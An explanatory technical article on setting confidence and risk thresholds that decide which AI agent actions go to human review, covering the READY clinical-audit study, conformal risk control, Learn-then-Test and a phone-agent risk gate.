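An agent whose error rate is below the limit can still fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, an agent gets through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. If the operator instead plans a test of 628 cases and allows two errors, the agent with a 0.1% error rate passes 97% of the time. As with any Clopper–Pearson bound, the operator has to choose the size of the test in advance.

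### READY: 16 agents and 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, applied this kind of procedure to 16 agent systems. Each agent answered 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's records and returned one of four verdicts: "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". An indeterminate verdict counted as correct if it matched the reference answer. The agent also gave its confidence as a percentage, which served as the score.

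The team chose a threshold for each agent on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. The target applies to the agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the coverage, a is the share of accepted audits that are right, and h is the share of reviewed audits that end up right. The team had no reviewers and assumed h = 0.90. A threshold qualifies if reliability still meets the target with a set to its 95% lower bound.

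The main comparison is between two agents that did almost equally well without help on the first half of the cases. The accuracy figures for the second half are calculated from the published results for each verdict.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence, first half | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Share sent to review at a 76% target, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
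| Reliability with review, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound on that reliability | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Right without review, second half (calculated) | 69.3% | 75.2% |

Both agents qualify, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews. Chatrath and colleagues say this is because Sonnet 5's confidence better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. That explanation fits the first half of the data, which they used to choose the thresholds. But on the second half, Sonnet 5 was also about six percentage points more accurate, so the two agents were less evenly matched than they appear in the headline comparison.

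A 76% target for the whole system also permits many errors in the audits accepted without review. The published figures imply that 22% of GPT-5.4's accepted audits and 16% of Sonnet 5's were wrong. An operator who wants to control the agent's own error rate has to set a separate limit for accepted cases.

To allow for luck in choosing the threshold, the team required a margin of 5 points, so a threshold had to reach 81% on the first half to be tested at 76% on the second. Across 31 targets and 16 agents, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this margin and 46% without it. The 95% includes thresholds that send every case to a person, which qualify automatically at these targets if reviewers are right 90% of the time. The margin is not always enough. With 10.9% of its cases sent to review, GLM-5.2 had a measured reliability of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but the lower bound was 72.5%,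 so it did not qualify. Even perfect reviewers would not have changed that, because they would have seen so few of its cases.

### Scores with few distinct values

A threshold can separate only cases with different scores. If an agent states 100% confidence on two thirds of its cases and 95% on the rest, a threshold can only send none of the cases, the 95% third, or all of them to the operator for review.

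In the READY study, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values. With a reliability target of 71%, its threshold sent 33.6% of cases to review. With a target of 76%, all cases went to review, because no threshold reached the required 81% on the first half of the data. On the second half, the threshold used for the 71% target had a reliability of 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%, so it would have met the 76% target too. But the team couldn't choose it based on that result, because the second half would then no longer have been a fresh test.

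Jumps like this can outweigh the benefit of a better ranking. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence had the highest AUROC of all 16 agents, at 0.711. Yet at the 76% target, Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. An operator can avoid some of the extra review by adding a second factor that breaks ties, or by training the model to give finer scores. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar plateaus with coarse stated confidence on mathematics problems, and a smoother curve with a score read from inside the model.

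### One threshold, four kinds of verdict

The pooled results for the second half show how much a single threshold can hide:

| Verdict | Right | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| No | 0.657 | 0.891 |
| Indeterminate: lack of data | 0.544 | 0.839 |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | 0.336 | 0.797 |

Success fell by 52 percentage points from the first row to the last, but confidence fell by only 10. "Ambiguous" verdicts made up at most 8% of any agent's verdicts, so an agent could meet its overall target even if most of the ambiguous verdicts it accepted were wrong.

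The kind of verdict is also useful information. For comparison, Chatrath and colleagues sent every indeterminate verdict to review and applied the confidence threshold only to "yes" and "no". They had expected this to waste reviewers' time, but report that it took slightly less review on average than confidence alone, at 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%.

How much is sent to review also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a serious procedural error, sometimes despite reaching a correct verdict. When the team counted these runs as failures, the AUROCs changed little, but the average share sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

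### What READY assumes about reviewers

Reviewers are assumed to get 90% of cases right, which limits the whole system to about 90%, however good the agent is. If they get only 80% right, the average share of cases sent to review rises from 53.0% to 76.3%, and every case goes to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target.

The study also calculates how accurate reviewers must be for each threshold to qualify. At the 76% target, they must get at least 67.7% of Sonnet 5's reviewed cases right, and 80.5% of GPT-5.4's. If reviewers caught half of the agent's errors and never changed a right verdict to a wrong one, the published figures imply that about 78% of the reviewed cases would end up right for either agent. Sonnet 5's threshold would then still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not.

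Reviewers may also do worse on the cases they receive, because those are the ones that were hard for the agent. An operator should therefore measure reviewers' success on cases below the threshold, not on a random sample of all cases.

### Conformal risk control

Holding back half of the labeled cases for a test leaves fewer for choosing the threshold. Two statistical methods avoid this by using the same cases to choose a threshold and to support a guarantee about it.

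Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a limit α on the average loss. For an agent, the loss can be 1 if an action is wrong and goes ahead without review, and 0 otherwise. With n past actions whose outcomes are known, the operator chooses the lowest threshold τ for which

(wrong actions with score ≥ τ, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 comes from assuming that the next action will be a mistake that goes unreviewed. With 999 past actions and a limit of 5%, the operator can lower the threshold until 49 wrong actions score above it. The next action then has at most a 5% chance of being both wrong and unreviewed.

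The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, which would lead to a high threshold. It needs two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new actions carries no information. The new action is then as likely as any of the old ones to be one of the few mistakes that get through. Agents can violate this assumption even if nothing changes after deployment, because steps from the same run tend to succeed or fail together. Treating each run as one case avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases.

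The second assumption is that raising the threshold never increases the loss. This is true for the share of all actions that are wrong and unreviewed, but not for the error rate among the unreviewed actions, which rose at many steps when Bacellar raised the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the assumption fails, the loss under their rule can far exceed the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develop theory for such cases.

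The share of all actions that are wrong and unreviewed differs from the error rate among unreviewed actions. If the agent handles 60% of actions without review, and 5% of all actions are both wrong and unreviewed, its error rate on the unreviewed actions is 5 / 60 = 8.3%.

The limit also applies to the average over the sets of past cases that the operator might have drawn, so a single set can lead to a higher error rate. In one experiment, researchers set a limit of 10% on the share of tumor tissue that an image model misses, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. An operator has only one set of past cases and can't tell whether it leads to an error rate above the limit.

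### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for the particular threshold the operator chooses. For each candidate threshold, it uses past cases to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds a limit α, and the operator chooses among the thresholds for which that hypothesis is rejected. The chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α is at most δ, the allowed failure rate.

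Trying many thresholds would normally require a stricter test for each. The operator can avoid this by fixing the order in advance, usually from the highest threshold down, and stopping at the first failure. In this example, the limit is 5% and the confidence level is 95%:

| Threshold | Cases above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% | Passes |
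| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 6.4% | Fails, stop |

The operator chooses 0.90. The simple rule would have chosen 0.85, where the observed error rate is also below 5%. The procedure can choose a threshold that is truly too low only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Learn-then-Test works for the error rate among unreviewed actions because it doesn't assume that a higher threshold is always safer. It requires the cases to be independent and to come from the same source as future ones. It can also fail to find an acceptable threshold, as Bacellar's guaranteed rule often did.

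Sometimes this is unavoidable. Suppose an agent is wrong in a share μ of cases and the limit for unreviewed cases is α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the system must then hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases, even with a score that ranks them perfectly. For an agent that is wrong 20% of the time and a limit of 5%, this is 15.8%. An operator can calculate the minimum before building any score at all.

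Kotte tested several bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. At limits of 20% or lower, the most successful method found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of them, mainly because the models made too many errors. Their error rates were between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets. When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's overall error rate exceeded the limit, 14 of the 16 thresholds failed to keep the error rate within the limit.

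### A phone agent with a 5% limit

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a separate model estimates the risk that the action will do harm, such as sending money to the wrong person. The phone executes the action if the risk score is at or below a threshold, so a higher threshold allows more actions here. For each rejected action, a second model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

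With a limit of 5%, the method set the threshold at 0.952. The phone executed 967 of 1,075 proposed actions (89.95%), and 26 of those it executed were harmful (2.42% of all proposed actions). Feng and colleagues call the 1,075 actions a "held-out calibration pool", which doesn't make clear whether they also used them to choose the threshold. If they did, the 2.42% was not measured on new cases.

The result is within the limit, but the threshold may still be a poor choice. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the phone executed 922 actions, 6 of them harmful. The more lenient threshold added 45 actions, 20 of them harmful. Conformal risk control selects the most lenient threshold the limit allows, whether or not the extra actions are worth the risk. An operator who knows how damaging errors are would probably have chosen a stricter threshold.

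In another test with the same threshold, the phone executed 93.30% of the actions and the harmful share was 5.67%, above the limit. This test apparently included actions that the second model released after the threshold had stopped them. The guarantee covers only the rule the operator calibrated, so the calibration must include any later step that lets actions through.

Feng and colleagues also tested the system on 150 phone tasks designed to provoke harm. The system executed harmful actions in 4.37% of all steps, or 5.34% of the steps it executed, so whether it stayed below 5% depends on which share the operator meant to limit. The guarantee doesn't formally apply to these tasks because they came from a different source than the calibration data.

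### An average, not a promise about one action

Neither method provides a guarantee about any particular action. A 5% limit means that at most 5% of cases similar to the past ones go wrong, and those errors may all fall on one kind of action, such as refunds.

An operator can average errors over smaller groups by setting a separate limit for each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this within a single tool call by giving each type of field its own threshold and limit. In a payment, for example, the recipient could have a stricter limit than the note. The method pools high-risk types that have too few cases for a guarantee of their own.

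Each type of action with its own error limit needs its own data. Conformal risk control can't accept any action at a 1% limit with fewer than 99 past cases of that type, or at a 0.1% limit with fewer than 999, because the formula adds one error to the observed count, and with so few cases that error alone exceeds the limit.
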